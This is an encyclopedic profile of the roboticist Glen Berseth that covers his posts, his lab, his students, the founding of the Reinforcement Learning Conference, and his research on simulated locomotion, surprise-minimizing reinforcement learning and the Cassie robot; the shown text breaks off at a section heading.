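# Glen Berseth: career and research, from character animation to robot learning

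## What posts has Glen Berseth held, and who are the main collaborators and students?

Glen Berseth is a Canadian computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning and robotics. He is a professor at Université de Montréal, a core academic member of Mila (the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute) and co-director of the Robotics and Embodied AI Lab (REAL). Before robotics, he worked in computer animation, first on simulated crowds and then on simulated bodies that had to keep their balance. He helped found the Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC), which first met in 2024.

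Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that bring high total reward over time. For example, a two-legged robot learning to walk has a *policy*, usually a neural network, that maps its joint angles and body tilt to motor commands. After each step the robot receives a *reward*, a number that might be high for moving forward and low for falling over, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A *value function* estimates the total future reward from a given state, or from a given action in that state. The value is low when the robot is still on its feet but tipping badly, because it is about to fall. *Exploration* means trying actions whose results are not yet known, which the robot must do because it starts out unable to walk. *Generalization* means that the policy also works in conditions it wasn't trained on, such as on gravel after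 training on a flat floor, or on a robot with longer legs. Since falls break hardware, researchers often train the policy in a physics simulator and then run it on the physical robot, which is called *sim-to-real transfer*.

### From York to Montréal

Berseth earned a BSc with honours and an MSc in computer science at York University in Toronto, according to *Glen Berseth*, a profile from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). The BSc date of 2012 comes from an aggregator page, ScholarLink's *Dr. Glen Berseth*, which also names Petros Faloutsos as the master's supervisor. Faloutsos co-wrote the York crowd papers, which is consistent with that. Berseth was already working on robots by 2012. CIFAR's list of Berseth's awards includes first place in that year's University Rover Challenge, a Mars Society contest, for a prototype Mars rover.

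Berseth's master's thesis, *Optimizing Simulated Crowd Behaviour* (2014), is about crowd simulation, in which each virtual pedestrian follows a steering algorithm, a rule for choosing each step toward a goal without bumping into anyone. No single setting of the algorithm's parameters is right for every use. In *SteerFit*, Berseth, Kapadia and colleagues (2014) point out that a computer game has to limit computation, even at some loss of quality, while an evacuation study needs a plausible crowd that gets out quickly and in good order. Developers had been tuning the parameters by hand for each use.

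SteerFit does the tuning automatically. The user picks a measure, such as the time the pedestrians need to reach their goals or the effort they spend, and an optimizer searches for the parameter values that score best on it. In one demonstration, the pedestrians start in a circle and each has to reach the point directly opposite, so every path runs through the middle. In the York technical report that includes this demonstration, Berseth, Faloutsos and Kapadia (2014) compare a collision-avoidance algorithm, ORCA, at its default settings with ORCA tuned for the shortest completion time. When two measures conflict, the user chooses a compromise from a Pareto front, the set of settings at which no measure can improve without another getting worse.

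The search in this work only adjusts the parameters of fixed steering rules, so it isn't reinforcement learning. But the approach of defining a score and searching for the behaviour carries over rather directly to the later work, where the score became a reward and the search was for a whole policy.

Berseth then did a doctorate at the University of British Columbia (UBC) with Michiel van de Panne, on teaching simulated bodies to move. He finished it in 2019 with support from NSERC, Canada's federal funder for science and engineering. That year he declined a postdoctoral scholarship from IVADO, a Montréal research consortium. He went instead to Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) in California, as a postdoc with the roboticist Sergey Levine. Sandusky (2021), in *CIFAR and Mila name five new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, describes the Berkeley team's work as teaching robots to walk,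 assemble furniture and clean rooms.

Berseth was working at Université de Montréal by December 2021 and may have started a term earlier. Sandusky places him there on 6 December 2021. On his website, Berseth dates the entry for his robot learning course September 2021, which would suggest he started that autumn, but the entry links to the winter 2023 timetable, so he must have edited it later.

At Mila, Berseth is a "core academic member", a status that matters mostly to students. Mila grants no degrees, so its students enrol at a partner university and work under a Mila professor. Mila's instructions allow applicants to name up to three core academic members as potential supervisors, regardless of the professors' universities, and to express interest in associate members separately. Mila also has core industry members, and it has announced Pascal Vincent's move from core academic to core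 industry member.

Berseth was first appointed a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in the December 2021 announcement, along with four others at Mila. The chair is a research grant that comes with a title. *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Brooks, 2025) explains that holders get five years of dedicated funding for research and for training students. CIFAR helps run the programme as part of the national AI strategy, and the three national institutes are Mila, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Mila nominated its own first chairs, and an international scientific committee took part in the process, according to the McGill Reporter's *Six McGill researchers named Canada CIFAR AI (CCAI) Chairs*.

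CIFAR renewed the chair on 21 May 2026, in a round that put $24 million into 42 new and renewed chairs (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*). That is an average of about $570,000 each, though Davidson gives no individual amounts. Jason Peng of Simon Fraser University, one of Berseth's collaborators from the UBC years, received a new chair in the same round.

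Berseth's present rank is uncertain. Mila's English profile, *Glen Berseth*, lists him as an assistant professor, while the French version lists him as *professeur agrégé*, which in Québec normally means associate professor. Both versions date from November 2026. The French title already appeared on a copy of the profile from October 2025, two months after Berseth signed a job notice as assistant professor. He may have been promoted in 2025 without Mila updating the English page, or the French title may be a translation error. The two pages also differ in other ways (the English one lists ten current students and researchers, the French one four). A promotion seems more likely, but this is a guess until it can be checked against the university's own record.

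### The lab, the teaching and the students

The Robotics and Embodied AI Lab (REAL) is part of both Mila and the university's department of computer science and operations research (DIRO). Its stated purpose is to make "generalist robots and other embodied agents". A generalist robot system, in this sense, can do many different tasks, on more than one kind of robot, in places that haven't been specially prepared for it. In April 2025 the lab had over 30 members, four research assistants and ties to four professors around Montréal, according to *Open Postdoc Position in Robotics/RL/ML* (Berseth, 2025).

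The other director is Liam Paull, an associate professor whose doctorate at the University of New Brunswick was on planning for underwater vehicles. Paull later led a self-driving car project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mila's *Liam Paull* describes research on how robots represent the world, including simultaneous localization and mapping, in which a robot builds a map while working out its own position on it. Very roughly, Paull's side of the lab studies how robots represent their surroundings and the uncertainty in those representations, while Berseth's side studies how robots should learn to act.

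The two sides overlap in practice. A hiring notice from August 2025, Berseth's *[jobs] Postdoc positions at Mila in ML, RL, and Robotics*, lists the two directors together on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and on real-time reinforcement learning, where the environment keeps changing while the agent chooses an action.

Berseth's hiring notices also give some idea of whom he wants to work with in Montréal. The August 2025 call pairs him with Aaron Courville on agents built from language models, and with Doina Precup on continual learning, in which a model must keep learning new things over a long period. An earlier one, Berseth (2024), in *[Jobs] PostDoc position in RL at Mila*, was a joint search with Marc Bellemare, when their two groups had about 20 students in total. In a third, *Open PostDoc Position in Machine Learning*,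 Berseth and Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, seek someone to connect theory with high-impact applications. The notices do not show that anyone took these jobs or that joint projects followed.

He teaches two courses at the university. IFT 6163, on robot learning, covers deep reinforcement learning for controlling real systems, with units on learning from images and learning the reward function. IFT 6758B is a general data science course. Montréal also had a week-long robotics summer school in August 2022, which Berseth describes as an extension that many of the city's robotics groups supported. Participants practised on the Go1, a four-legged robot, and some were named champions.

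Berseth's first doctoral students in Montréal included Albert Zhan, who worked on deep reinforcement learning and robotics, and Charlie Gauthier, who worked on those subjects and sim-to-real transfer. Adriana Hugessen, Léa Demeule and Roger Creus Castanyer were master's students. Hugessen worked on safe exploration and on unsupervised learning, which uses no labels or task rewards. Demeule worked on computer vision and signal processing. Creus Castanyer worked on reinforcement learning and robotics, and still publishes with Berseth. Mila lists Creus Castanyer as a co-author of GlyphBench, a suite of more than 360 game tasks for training language-model agents, and of a paper on making long training runs for such agents more efficient.

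Berseth and Paull jointly supervised Raj Ghugare, who joined the research group as a software developer. Ghugare was later first author of a 2024 paper with Berseth, Matthieu Geist and Benjamin Eysenbach on whether supervised learning can piece together plans from separate experiences.

Three of Tabitha Edith Lee's 2026 papers at Mila, on training curricula, world models and the safety of AI agents, also appear on Berseth's list. Lee is therefore a close collaborator, but the papers alone don't show whether Berseth is Lee's supervisor.

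Berseth's group currently has one postdoc, five doctoral students, two master's students, an intern and a collaborating researcher, according to the English profile at Mila. Four of the five doctoral students have a second supervisor, and for one of them, at McGill University, the other supervisor is the principal one. Shared supervision seems to be normal for Berseth's doctoral students, so a count of "Berseth's students" is slightly artificial.

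### The Reinforcement Learning Conference

The conference began after NeurIPS, one of the big machine learning conferences, left its usual workshop on deep reinforcement learning off the schedule. People in the field had used the workshop to catch up with each other. Berseth learned it was missing at ICML, another large conference, where he also ran into Amy Zhang, now at the University of Texas at Austin, and Eugene Vinitsky of New York University. He told the podcast TalkRL that Zhang proposed starting their own conference, and the three spent a few days deciding whether the idea made sense.

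They took it to Scott Niekum, Philip Thomas and Bruno Castro da Silva at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Andrew Barto and Rich Sutton had done much of the founding work on modern reinforcement learning.

Berseth justified the new conference on TalkRL by saying that the large conferences rarely put the particular problems of reinforcement learning first. He thought that specialist conferences might have sped up progress in computer vision. He said all the organizers loved an existing meeting, RLDM, but it leans towards psychology and cognitive science. There were also plenty of workshops (he counted eight or nine on reinforcement learning themes at one NeurIPS), but he wanted students to get proper credit for publishing. The organizers chose a broad scope. They even considered "sequential decision making" for the name, and Berseth welcomed papers on planning, on imitating another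 agent's behaviour, and on supervised methods that do a similar job.

The review system was the more experimental part, and Berseth credited most of it to Martha White and Adam White. Many conferences assign each paper three or four reviewers and usually respond to erratic decisions by adding another. RLC planned to use two. A senior reviewer who knew the topic well would check that the paper was new and technically correct, and give the authors detailed comments. The second reviewer could be more of a generalist. Neither was supposed to predict the paper's importance because, as Berseth noted, some of the field's most cited papers were barely accepted by the conferences that published them.

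A simple statistical objection to this is that averaging fewer reviews gives a noisier result. If each review equals the paper's true quality plus independent noise with variance σ², the average of *n* reviews has variance σ²/*n*, so going from four reviews to two doubles the variance. To break even, each of the two reviews must have half the noise variance of the old ones. Berseth argues that this can happen because σ² rises with *n*, as asking the same pool of people for more reviews makes each review worse. Dropping the question about future importance should also help, since reviewers probably disagree most about that. It is a reasonable bet, but it relies heavily on the senior reviewer, because only a generalist is left to object if that person misreads the paper.

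The first meeting, in Amherst in August 2024, drew 550 researchers. UMass Amherst reports nearly 300 submissions and 115 accepted papers, an acceptance rate of just under 40 percent. Niekum, one of the organizers, called it a "huge success", but attendance is weak evidence of how well the reviewing worked. Testing the two-reviewer design properly would require sending the same papers through both systems and comparing the decisions.

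Berseth had hoped to hold the second meeting in Europe with the organizers of a European workshop, who got in touch almost as soon as he and his colleagues announced the first. It went instead to the University of Alberta, where Sutton teaches. The organizers chose Montréal, Berseth's own city, for the third. *Call for Papers* (Saha, 2025) invited work for that meeting, on 16–19 August 2026, and its topics now include AI alignment and learning from human feedback alongside the traditional ones.

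## What did Berseth's doctoral work at UBC show about teaching simulated bodies to move?

After working at York on where simulated pedestrians should walk, Berseth worked at UBC on how a simulated body can walk at all. In ordinary character animation, an artist sets each pose or copies it from motion capture, a recording of a person moving, and the software doesn't simulate forces that could make the character fall. In physics-based animation, a simulator computes the motion from gravity, contact with the ground and the turning forces (torques) at the joints. A program called a controller has to choose the torques, many times a second, so that the body stays upright and gets where it is supposed to go.

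A simulated body usually can't walk by replaying the joint angles of a recorded walk. No motor holds up its pelvis, so it can only move itself by pushing on the ground, and small errors grow until it falls over. Peng (2017) notes in *Developing Locomotion Skills with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that animators had widely adopted simulated cloth and fluids, which need no controller, while simulated characters remained difficult.

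Michiel van de Panne's group was studying how to make simulated characters move long before Berseth arrived. SIMBICON, a 2007 controller listed in van de Panne's *Projects and Publications*, used hand-written balance rules to make simulated two-legged characters walk. Deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a large neural network, offered a way to learn such rules instead.

Berseth's main collaborator on this work was Xue Bin (Jason) Peng, then a master's student. Peng was first author of their joint papers of 2015, 2016 and 2017. The 2016 and 2017 papers were Peng's projects, though Berseth contributed substantially to both. According to the preface to Peng's master's thesis, Peng designed and built the learning systems and ran the experiments, van de Panne set the direction, and Berseth helped with the coding, the results and the writing.

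### Choosing the next leap

In *Terrain-Adaptive Locomotion Skills Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Peng, Berseth and van de Panne trained a simulated dog to run over gaps, steps, walls and slopes. The simulation was two-dimensional, like a side-scrolling game. Before each leap, the policy received 83 numbers describing the body and 200 ground heights covering the next ten metres. It output 29 settings for the leap, such as target joint angles, and a hand-designed controller turned these into torques. The reward was highest when the dog ran at 4 metres per second, and zero when it fell.

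The 2015 version relied on a few terrain features that the researchers picked by hand. Learning from raw heights removed that step, but one policy had trouble learning motions as different as a long jump over a gap and a slow run up a slope. The researchers therefore used several actor-critic pairs, each with an *actor*, which is a policy, and a *critic*, which is a value function for that actor's actions.

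All the actor-critic pairs shared the early layers of one network, which processed the terrain and the body's state, and the network branched near the end. Before each leap, every actor output a candidate action, its critic scored that action, and the dog performed the one with the highest score.

The three actors started from a fast run, a slow run and a long jump, which made them more likely to specialize. During training the system sometimes picked an actor with a lower score or added random noise to a leap. It moved an actor towards the noisy leap only if the result was better than the critics had predicted.

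With three actor-critic pairs, the dog ran an average of 2,094 metres over mixed obstacles before falling, compared with 1,095 metres with a single pair and 194 metres with a method that could only choose among eight fixed leaps. On narrow gaps, the distances were 176, 38 and 74 metres respectively. Six pairs learned less well than two or three, probably because each experience could train only one pair.

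The policies generalized poorly to obstacles that weren't in their training terrain. One trained on mixed obstacles without slopes lasted 80 metres when Peng and colleagues added slopes, while a policy trained on the terrain with slopes lasted 1,364 metres. But a policy trained on slopes and all the obstacles lasted 1,545 metres on terrain with only slopes and gaps, compared with 1,916 metres for a policy trained specifically on that terrain. The researchers trained a separate policy for each type of terrain.

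### Planning footsteps

*DeepLoco* (Peng, Berseth and colleagues, 2017) moved from a two-dimensional dog to a three-dimensional biped, 1.6 metres tall, which also had to avoid falling sideways and choose a route. It split control between two policies that ran at different speeds. Peng and Berseth wrote the paper with van de Panne and KangKang Yin of the National University of Singapore, who had worked on SIMBICON.

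1. Twice a second, at the start of each step, a footstep planner received the state of the body, the task's goal and usually a map of ground heights around the character. The map was a 32 by 32 grid covering about 11 by 11 metres, most of it in front. The planner output positions for the next two footsteps and a direction for the body to face.
2. Thirty times a second, a joint controller received that footstep plan and a more detailed description of the body, including which feet were touching the ground and how far along the walking cycle it was. It output target angles for the joints.
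3. At each joint, a simple rule turned the target angle into a torque. The rule works like a damped spring: torque = k × (target angle − current angle) − d × (speed of rotation), where *k* and *d* are fixed stiffness and damping values. The physics ran at 3,000 steps a second.

The researchers first trained the joint controller on random footstep plans, rewarding it for placing the feet correctly and for resembling a reference walk. The reference came from about seven seconds of motion capture, and without it the controller failed to learn to walk. They then froze the joint controller and trained a new planner for each task. Training took about two days for the controller and a week for each planner, without graphics processors.

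They tested five tasks, scored from 0 to 1: following a narrow path through rocky ground (0.55), dribbling a soccer ball to a target (0.77), and reaching a target among pillars (0.56), large blocks (0.70) or moving obstacles (0.18). These scores don't rank the tasks very well, because a perfect score would sometimes require walking through an obstacle or moving the ball instantly. But the character did stumble around moving obstacles, especially the faster ones, even though the planner used a map of their velocities. One likely reason is that the joint controller had only learned to walk and turn at a constant speed, so the character couldn't stop to let an obstacle pass.

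Peng and colleagues also trained a single policy to do everything for path following and dribbling, but it failed at both. This is good evidence for the split, at least with their learning algorithm. A planner that makes two decisions a second can try out whole footsteps, while a single policy has to discover a route through thousands of small joint movements. Nicolas Heess and colleagues had already used a hierarchy in 2016 to get a simulated humanoid through a slalom course, but DeepLoco added more natural walking, footstep plans and a wider range of tasks.

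The walking was also fairly robust. The character withstood a forward push of 200 newtons for a quarter of a second and climbed 16 percent slopes, although it had trained only on flat ground. The paper attributes this to the exploration noise, which repeatedly pushed the body off course during training, so it had to learn to recover. After adjusting for body size, the learned controller was about as robust as SIMBICON, which uses hand-written rules.

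### Adding skills without losing old ones

The 2016 work produced a separate policy for each terrain. Training a single policy on one terrain after another is difficult because a network tends to forget old tasks when it learns a new one, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Progressive Reinforcement Learning with Distillation for Multi-Skilled Motion Control* (2018), by Berseth, Cheng Xie, Paul Cernek and van de Panne, proposed PLAiD, a method that alternates between learning a skill and merging it with the earlier ones. Berseth and Xie contributed equally.

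Suppose a two-dimensional walker can already handle flat ground and has to learn steps. PLAiD copies the existing policy and trains the copy on steps, which is faster than starting from scratch. The copy may forget how to handle flat ground, but the original is kept. The two policies then serve as experts for a third, the student, which learns to output the original's actions on flat ground and the copy's actions on steps. This merging, called *distillation*, is supervised learning, so it needs no reward. The student then becomes the existing policy for the next terrain.

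A student that has seen only an expert's successful walks doesn't learn what to do after its own mistakes. PLAiD therefore gives the student more and more control of the body during distillation. Throughout, the student learns to copy what the expert would do, including in the awkward positions it gets into.

The first policies also received no information about the terrain. The researchers added 50 ground heights as inputs and set the weights connecting them to the old network to zero, so the enlarged network behaved exactly as before until training changed those weights.

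The walker learned flat ground, an incline, steps, slopes and gaps, in that order. Berseth and colleagues compared PLAiD with three other ways of training it:

| Method | Change in reward on the first four terrains by the end | Average final reward on all five |
|---|---|---|
| Merge after each new terrain (PLAiD) | +6.3% | 0.698 |
| Train on one terrain after another, merge once at the end | +0.4% | 0.723 |
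| Train on all the terrains so far together | +0.9% | 0.688 |
| Train on one terrain after another, never merge | −14.7% | 0.647 |

(The paper prints −2.4 percent for merging once, but that average includes the fifth terrain. Over the same four terrains as the other rows, it is +0.4 percent.)

Merging clearly reduced forgetting. The case for merging after every terrain is weaker, since a single merge at the end gave a slightly higher final reward, although a caption in the paper credits PLAiD with the highest. The gap is small and the averages have no error bars, so the order of the top three doesn't show much. PLAiD's advantage is more practical. It needs to keep only two policies at a time and produces a usable all-round policy after every terrain, which matters if nobody knows in advance how many skills the character will need.

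However, the policy that never merged did best on gaps, the last terrain, scoring 0.626 against 0.529 for PLAiD. The method also requires the student's inputs to show which skill it needs. They do for steps and gaps, but they would look the same for walking and jogging on flat ground.

### Trying better actions

In all of this work, exploration meant adding random noise to actions. The more joints a body has, the less likely it is that a random change to all of them will be an improvement, and on a physical robot a bad guess can break something. In *Model-Based Action Exploration for Learning Dynamic Motion Skills*, Berseth and van de Panne (2018) used a learned model of the dynamics to make better guesses about which actions to try. Berseth led the project. Only he and van de Panne are listed on the preprint, but van de Panne also lists Alex Kyriazis, Ivan Zinin and William Choi as co-authors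 on the conference version.

The model learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action. Suppose a biped is tipping forward. The policy outputs an action, the model predicts the pose that would follow, and the value function gives that pose a low score. Since the model and the value function are both neural networks, calculus gives the direction in which to change the action to raise the score. If *f* is the model, *V* the value function, *x* the state and *u* the action, the new action is

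u + α × ∂V(f(x, u))/∂u

where α sets the size of the change. The biped tries the adjusted action, and training continues on whatever actually happens. The model therefore doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its suggestions are better than random ones. In practice the researchers used it for about a quarter of exploratory actions and kept random noise for the rest.

A simulated biped learned to walk about five times faster with this method. On HalfCheetah, a standard test with a running two-legged figure, the final reward more than tripled. On a simple reaching task, the method didn't speed up learning much, though the final policy was better. It helped only slightly in simulations of the Membrane robot, which moves objects by raising and lowering five points under a flexible surface. Berseth and van de Panne also trained the physical Membrane robot for about three hours with the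 method and three without it. The method seemed to help, but with one run of each, the experiment mainly showed that training on the hardware was feasible. A remaining weakness was that the method suggested wrong changes when the value function was wrong.

### Cassie in simulation

The animated characters were made of simple shapes and did not represent real machines. Cassie, built by Agility Robotics, is a real two-legged robot with springs in its legs and only ten motors for its 20 degrees of freedom (the independent ways it can move). In *Feedback Control For Cassie With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Xie, Berseth and colleagues trained a walking policy on a detailed simulation of the robot that included the limits of its motors. The paper lists Zhaoming Xie first and Berseth second, followed by Patrick Clary and Jonathan Hurst of Oregon State University, and van de Panne.

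Berseth and his colleagues started from a recording of the robot taking two steps under a hand-tuned controller. About 31 times a second, the policy received the robot's state and the matching point in the recording, and output corrections to the recorded joint angles. The reward measured how closely the robot followed the recording. Training took around two and a half hours on one processor thread, and the finished policy scored about 250 out of a possible 300. Retraining on faster and slower versions of the recording produced policies for other walking speeds, and blending two of them let the robot speed up or slow down.

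In simulation, the robot walked over uneven ground without information about the terrain and withstood pushes to the pelvis. It tolerated a 5-millisecond delay in its sensor readings but quickly fell when the delay was 10 milliseconds, which leaves little margin for delays in a physical robot.

Xie and colleagues did not run the policy on a physical Cassie robot. They thought the results gave some confidence that it could work there, but warned that dealing with the mismatch between simulation and reality might take more work. Xie and van de Panne published a sim-to-real follow-up in 2019 without Berseth. Berseth returned to Cassie as a postdoc at Berkeley, this time working with the physical robot.

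### The thesis and its case for harder tests

Berseth's 2019 thesis presents five contributions. The first is a study of brachiation, the way gibbons swing through trees, and does not appear in the papers above. It compares parametric models, which have a fixed number of adjustable values, with non-parametric models, which can grow as data comes in. The next three are two-level control, exploration with a learned model, and the progressive merging of skills. Two-level control also forms a chapter of Peng's thesis. The five contributions do not include the 2016 terrain work or the Cassie study.

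The last contribution is an argument about benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare algorithms. In *Scalable deep reinforcement learning for physics-based motion control*, Berseth argues that reinforcement learning needed well-made, interesting environments, just as computer vision had benefited from large, carefully prepared datasets.

In *Terrain RL Simulator*, Berseth, Peng and van de Panne (2018) noted that other researchers had recently solved popular walking tasks with very simple policies, or by randomly changing a network's weights and keeping what worked. Berseth and his co-authors took this as a sign that the tasks were too easy. They argued that difficulty depends on the variety of situations a body meets as well as on how many joints it has, so crossing one flat floor is a rather weak test of a policy.

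Berseth and colleagues released a free library of 89 simulated environments, many with terrain that changes randomly between attempts. It included tasks from the group's earlier papers and some it had tried and failed to solve. But they didn't publish scores for competing algorithms across the library, so it was unclear how much harder it was than existing tests or which algorithms would do best on it.

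## What did the Berkeley postdoc add?

At UBC, Berseth and his colleagues wrote a reward for each task, and the simulator put the character back on its feet after every fall. In Sergey Levine's group at Berkeley, Berseth studied how an agent could learn something useful without a reward written by a person, and how a physical robot could practise for days without constant help. Others in the group were asking similar questions. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists three things a real-world system needs: learning from camera images, rewards that the robot works out for itself, and learning without resets (putting everything back in its starting position between attempts).

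### Rewarding the familiar

Most earlier methods for learning without a task reward encouraged the agent to seek novelty. This works in many video games, where nothing new happens unless the player does something clever. In *SMiRL* ("surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) instead trained the agent to avoid surprise. They argued that the real world already has plenty of novelty, from sources such as bad weather and other agents, so the hard part is keeping things stable. Berseth's team gave an oral presentation on SMiRL at ICLR 2021, a major machine learning conference.

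The agent keeps a probability model of the states it has seen so far in the current episode, or attempt. Each step works like this:

1. The policy chooses an action, which leads to a new state.
2. The agent receives the reward log *p*(new state), where *p* is the model fitted to the earlier states. Familiar states have a higher probability, so they earn more.
3. The agent adds the new state to its history and refits the model.

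The *surprise* of a state is −log *p*, and the average surprise is the entropy, which measures how varied the states are. Maximizing the reward therefore pushes the entropy down. (Strictly speaking, it pushes down an upper bound on the entropy, which is exact if the model is accurate.)

In the Tetris experiment, the board was 4 cells wide and 10 high, and each piece had three squares. For each cell, the model stored θ, the fraction of earlier boards in which that cell was filled. The reward for a board was the sum over its cells of log θ for each filled cell and log(1 − θ) for each empty one.

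If a cell high on the board was filled in only one of the first ten boards, its θ is 0.1. Leaving it empty then adds log 0.9, or about −0.11, to the reward, while filling it adds log 0.1, or about −2.30. A piece that fills three such cells therefore lowers the reward by about 6.6 compared with leaving them empty. Blocks in the bottom row lower it much less, because those cells are often filled. Since new pieces keep arriving, the agent can only keep the upper cells empty for long by clearing rows, which is the aim of Tetris.

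The reward for a board depends on what came before it. If the same cell had been filled in nine of the ten boards, it would contribute −2.30 when empty and −0.11 when filled. A policy given only the board couldn't distinguish these two cases, and its value function would give both the same estimate. SMiRL therefore gives the policy the board, all the θ values and the number of steps taken. The policy needs the step count because one more filled board moves θ from 0.1 to 0.18 after ten boards, but only to about 0.11 after a hundred. With this information, the task becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that standard algorithms can handle.

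It also lets the policy plan for changes in its own model. Berseth explains in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (2020) that the agent can earn reward by visiting familiar states or states that will make later ones more familiar. Building a shelter, for example, is unfamiliar at first, but it then protects the agent from changing weather. Berseth attributes the more complex behaviour to this second way of earning reward.

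Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with ICM and RND, two methods that reward novelty, and with an "oracle" trained on the real task reward. SMiRL learned to play Tetris almost perfectly without dying, about as well as the oracle. The novelty-seeking agents made increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. The estimated entropy of the boards was 5.2 with SMiRL, 17.1 with random play and 18.6 with RND.

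In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, agents trained with SMiRL learned to dodge fireballs, while agents rewarded for novelty again got worse. SMiRL also reduced falls in a simulated two-legged body, which learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while the simulator threw boxes at it. When rewarded for novelty, the body jumped off the cliff, because there are many different ways to fall.

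Seeking and avoiding surprise can also work together. SMiRL alone didn't learn to walk well on a treadmill, but it did better with a novelty bonus that helped it explore. On a harder walking task that had its own reward, adding the SMiRL reward sped up learning and reduced falls. The researchers could also specify a pattern of Tetris blocks, such as a checkerboard, by putting it into the model's history at the start.

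The agents still needed some help. In Doom, they learned to die as quickly as possible because dying returned them to the familiar starting state, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agents stacked pieces in a single tower to end the game early. The researchers changed the game so that losing emptied the board without ending the episode. The agents didn't need a reward for good play, but the researchers had to prevent them from ending episodes early. This takes less work than designing a reward for every game, though it would be harder with a physical robot, which can't be made invulnerable.

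### What if nothing happens?

The main objection to SMiRL is that an agent in a quiet environment can minimize surprise by doing nothing. This is called the *dark room problem*, after the idea that an animal that only avoided surprise would find a dark room and stay there. Berseth and colleagues acknowledged the problem in the SMiRL paper and chose unstable environments for their main tests. They also measured entropy in some ordinary Atari games. In Berzerk, it was 177.1 with SMiRL and 180.0 with random play, so SMiRL had little disorder to remove.

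Berseth co-wrote two follow-ups in 2021, both listed in *Intrinsic Control*. One extended surprise minimization to agents that see only part of their environment, which gave them a reason to look around. In the other, a policy that sought surprise and a policy that reduced it competed for control of one body.

A simpler answer came from Berseth's own laboratory in Montréal. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose before each episode whether to seek surprise or avoid it. It makes this choice with a *bandit* algorithm, which tries both options and gradually favours the one with the higher score. The score is

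|H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of the states in the episode and H_random is the average entropy when the agent acts at random. Random actions don't respond to the environment, so a large difference in either direction suggests that the agent is controlling something. Suppose random actions give an entropy of 20, seeking surprise gives 30 and avoiding it gives 18. The scores are then 0.5 and 0.1, and the agent will mostly seek surprise.

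In an unchanging maze, an agent that only avoided surprise stood still, while the adaptive agent learned to seek surprise and found the goal. In Tetris, the adaptive agent learned to avoid surprise and played about as well as SMiRL. It also avoided surprise in a large field of randomly moving butterflies and caught more than half of them without any reward for it.

But the agent did worse in a smaller field, where seeking and avoiding surprise changed the entropy by about the same amount. It settled on seeking surprise and dodged the butterflies, although even a random agent caught most of them. The score measures how much the agent can influence its environment, and a high score doesn't always mean the agent is doing what a person would want.

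Hugessen and colleagues also tested the adaptive agent on five simplified Atari games that they hadn't designed for the purpose. It did about as well in Freeway as an agent trained on the game's score, and it had some success in Breakout. In Space Invaders, Seaquest and Asterix, good play and random play had similar entropy, so controlling entropy gave the agent little guidance. The method handles the dark room problem fairly well in small games, but it still needs a game in which good play coincides with order or disorder.

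### Learning from the user

Another way to avoid writing a reward is to get one from the person using the machine. Berseth worked on this with Levine and Anca Dragan, who studies how people and robots interact. *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a typing interface that treats a backspace as a sign that it chose the wrong word. It improved accuracy for 10 of 12 people who selected words by looking at them. In a pilot with one person who had a brain implant, it chose correctly 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 46.3 percent for a fixed interface. The researchers tested the fixed interface on signals recorded while the person was using X2T. This may have favoured X2T, because the gaze study found that users adapt to the interface they have.

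*ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to a simulated robot arm that 12 people steered with their eyes. The arm first practised useful movements on its own. Participants then only had to report success or failure while the system learned which movement they meant. The system improved results for most of them in under ten minutes of online training.

### Cassie on hardware

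Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Parameterized Locomotion Control of Bipedal Robots*, ran a learned controller on the physical Cassie robot, which Berseth had previously studied only in simulation. The team included Berseth, Levine and Jason Peng, and Koushil Sreenath, whose group had built an earlier controller for Cassie. They still trained in a simulator, because Cassie is as big as a person and falls easily. (Berseth's Montréal laboratory later worked on training without falls.)

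The new policy imitated a library of 1,331 computed gaits, covering 11 forward speeds, 11 sideways speeds and 11 body heights. It set the motors' target positions directly, rather than correcting a recorded walk as the 2018 policy did, so it was freer to depart from the reference motion when it had to recover. An operator could command the robot's speed, height and rate of turning. The library contained no turns, so the policy had to learn those from the reward.

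Simulators never match a real robot exactly, so the researchers varied the simulation during training, a technique called *domain randomization*. They set the masses and joint damping to between 75 and 115 percent of their usual values, varied the ground friction, added sensor noise and introduced delays of up to 30 milliseconds, three times the delay that had toppled the 2018 policy. The new policy also received the robot's recent movements and commands, which gave it some information about the current conditions.

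When training started with the full range of variation, the policy tended to stand still, because that was the easiest way to avoid falling. Li and colleagues fixed this by starting with the normal settings and widening the range over the first 2,000 rounds of training.

They then tested the policy in a more accurate simulator that was too slow for training. The policy could handle a range of speed and height commands more than four times as large as a conventional controller's, but it didn't always follow them exactly. When told to walk at 2 metres per second, it walked at about 1.2.

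On the physical robot, the policy withstood pushes with a rod, an unknown load and changes in ground friction. The most convincing test came by accident, when two motors in the right leg were partly damaged. Neither the factory controller nor the conventional one could still make the robot walk reliably, but the learned policy worked the first time the researchers ran it on the robot, without extra tuning.

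These hardware tests are impressive, but the researchers gave no success rates. They measured resistance to pushes only in simulation, using policies trained without domain randomization. The results support training on many gaits but don't show how much the randomization helped on the real robot. In Inverse's *no training wheels*, Yunzhu Li, an MIT doctoral student who wasn't involved, called the work state of the art for reinforcement learning on human-sized bipeds, but said that Cassie's movements still hadn't caught up with those of Boston Dynamics' robots. The collaboration continued with a paper on jumping in 2023 and *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024).

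### Tidying a room

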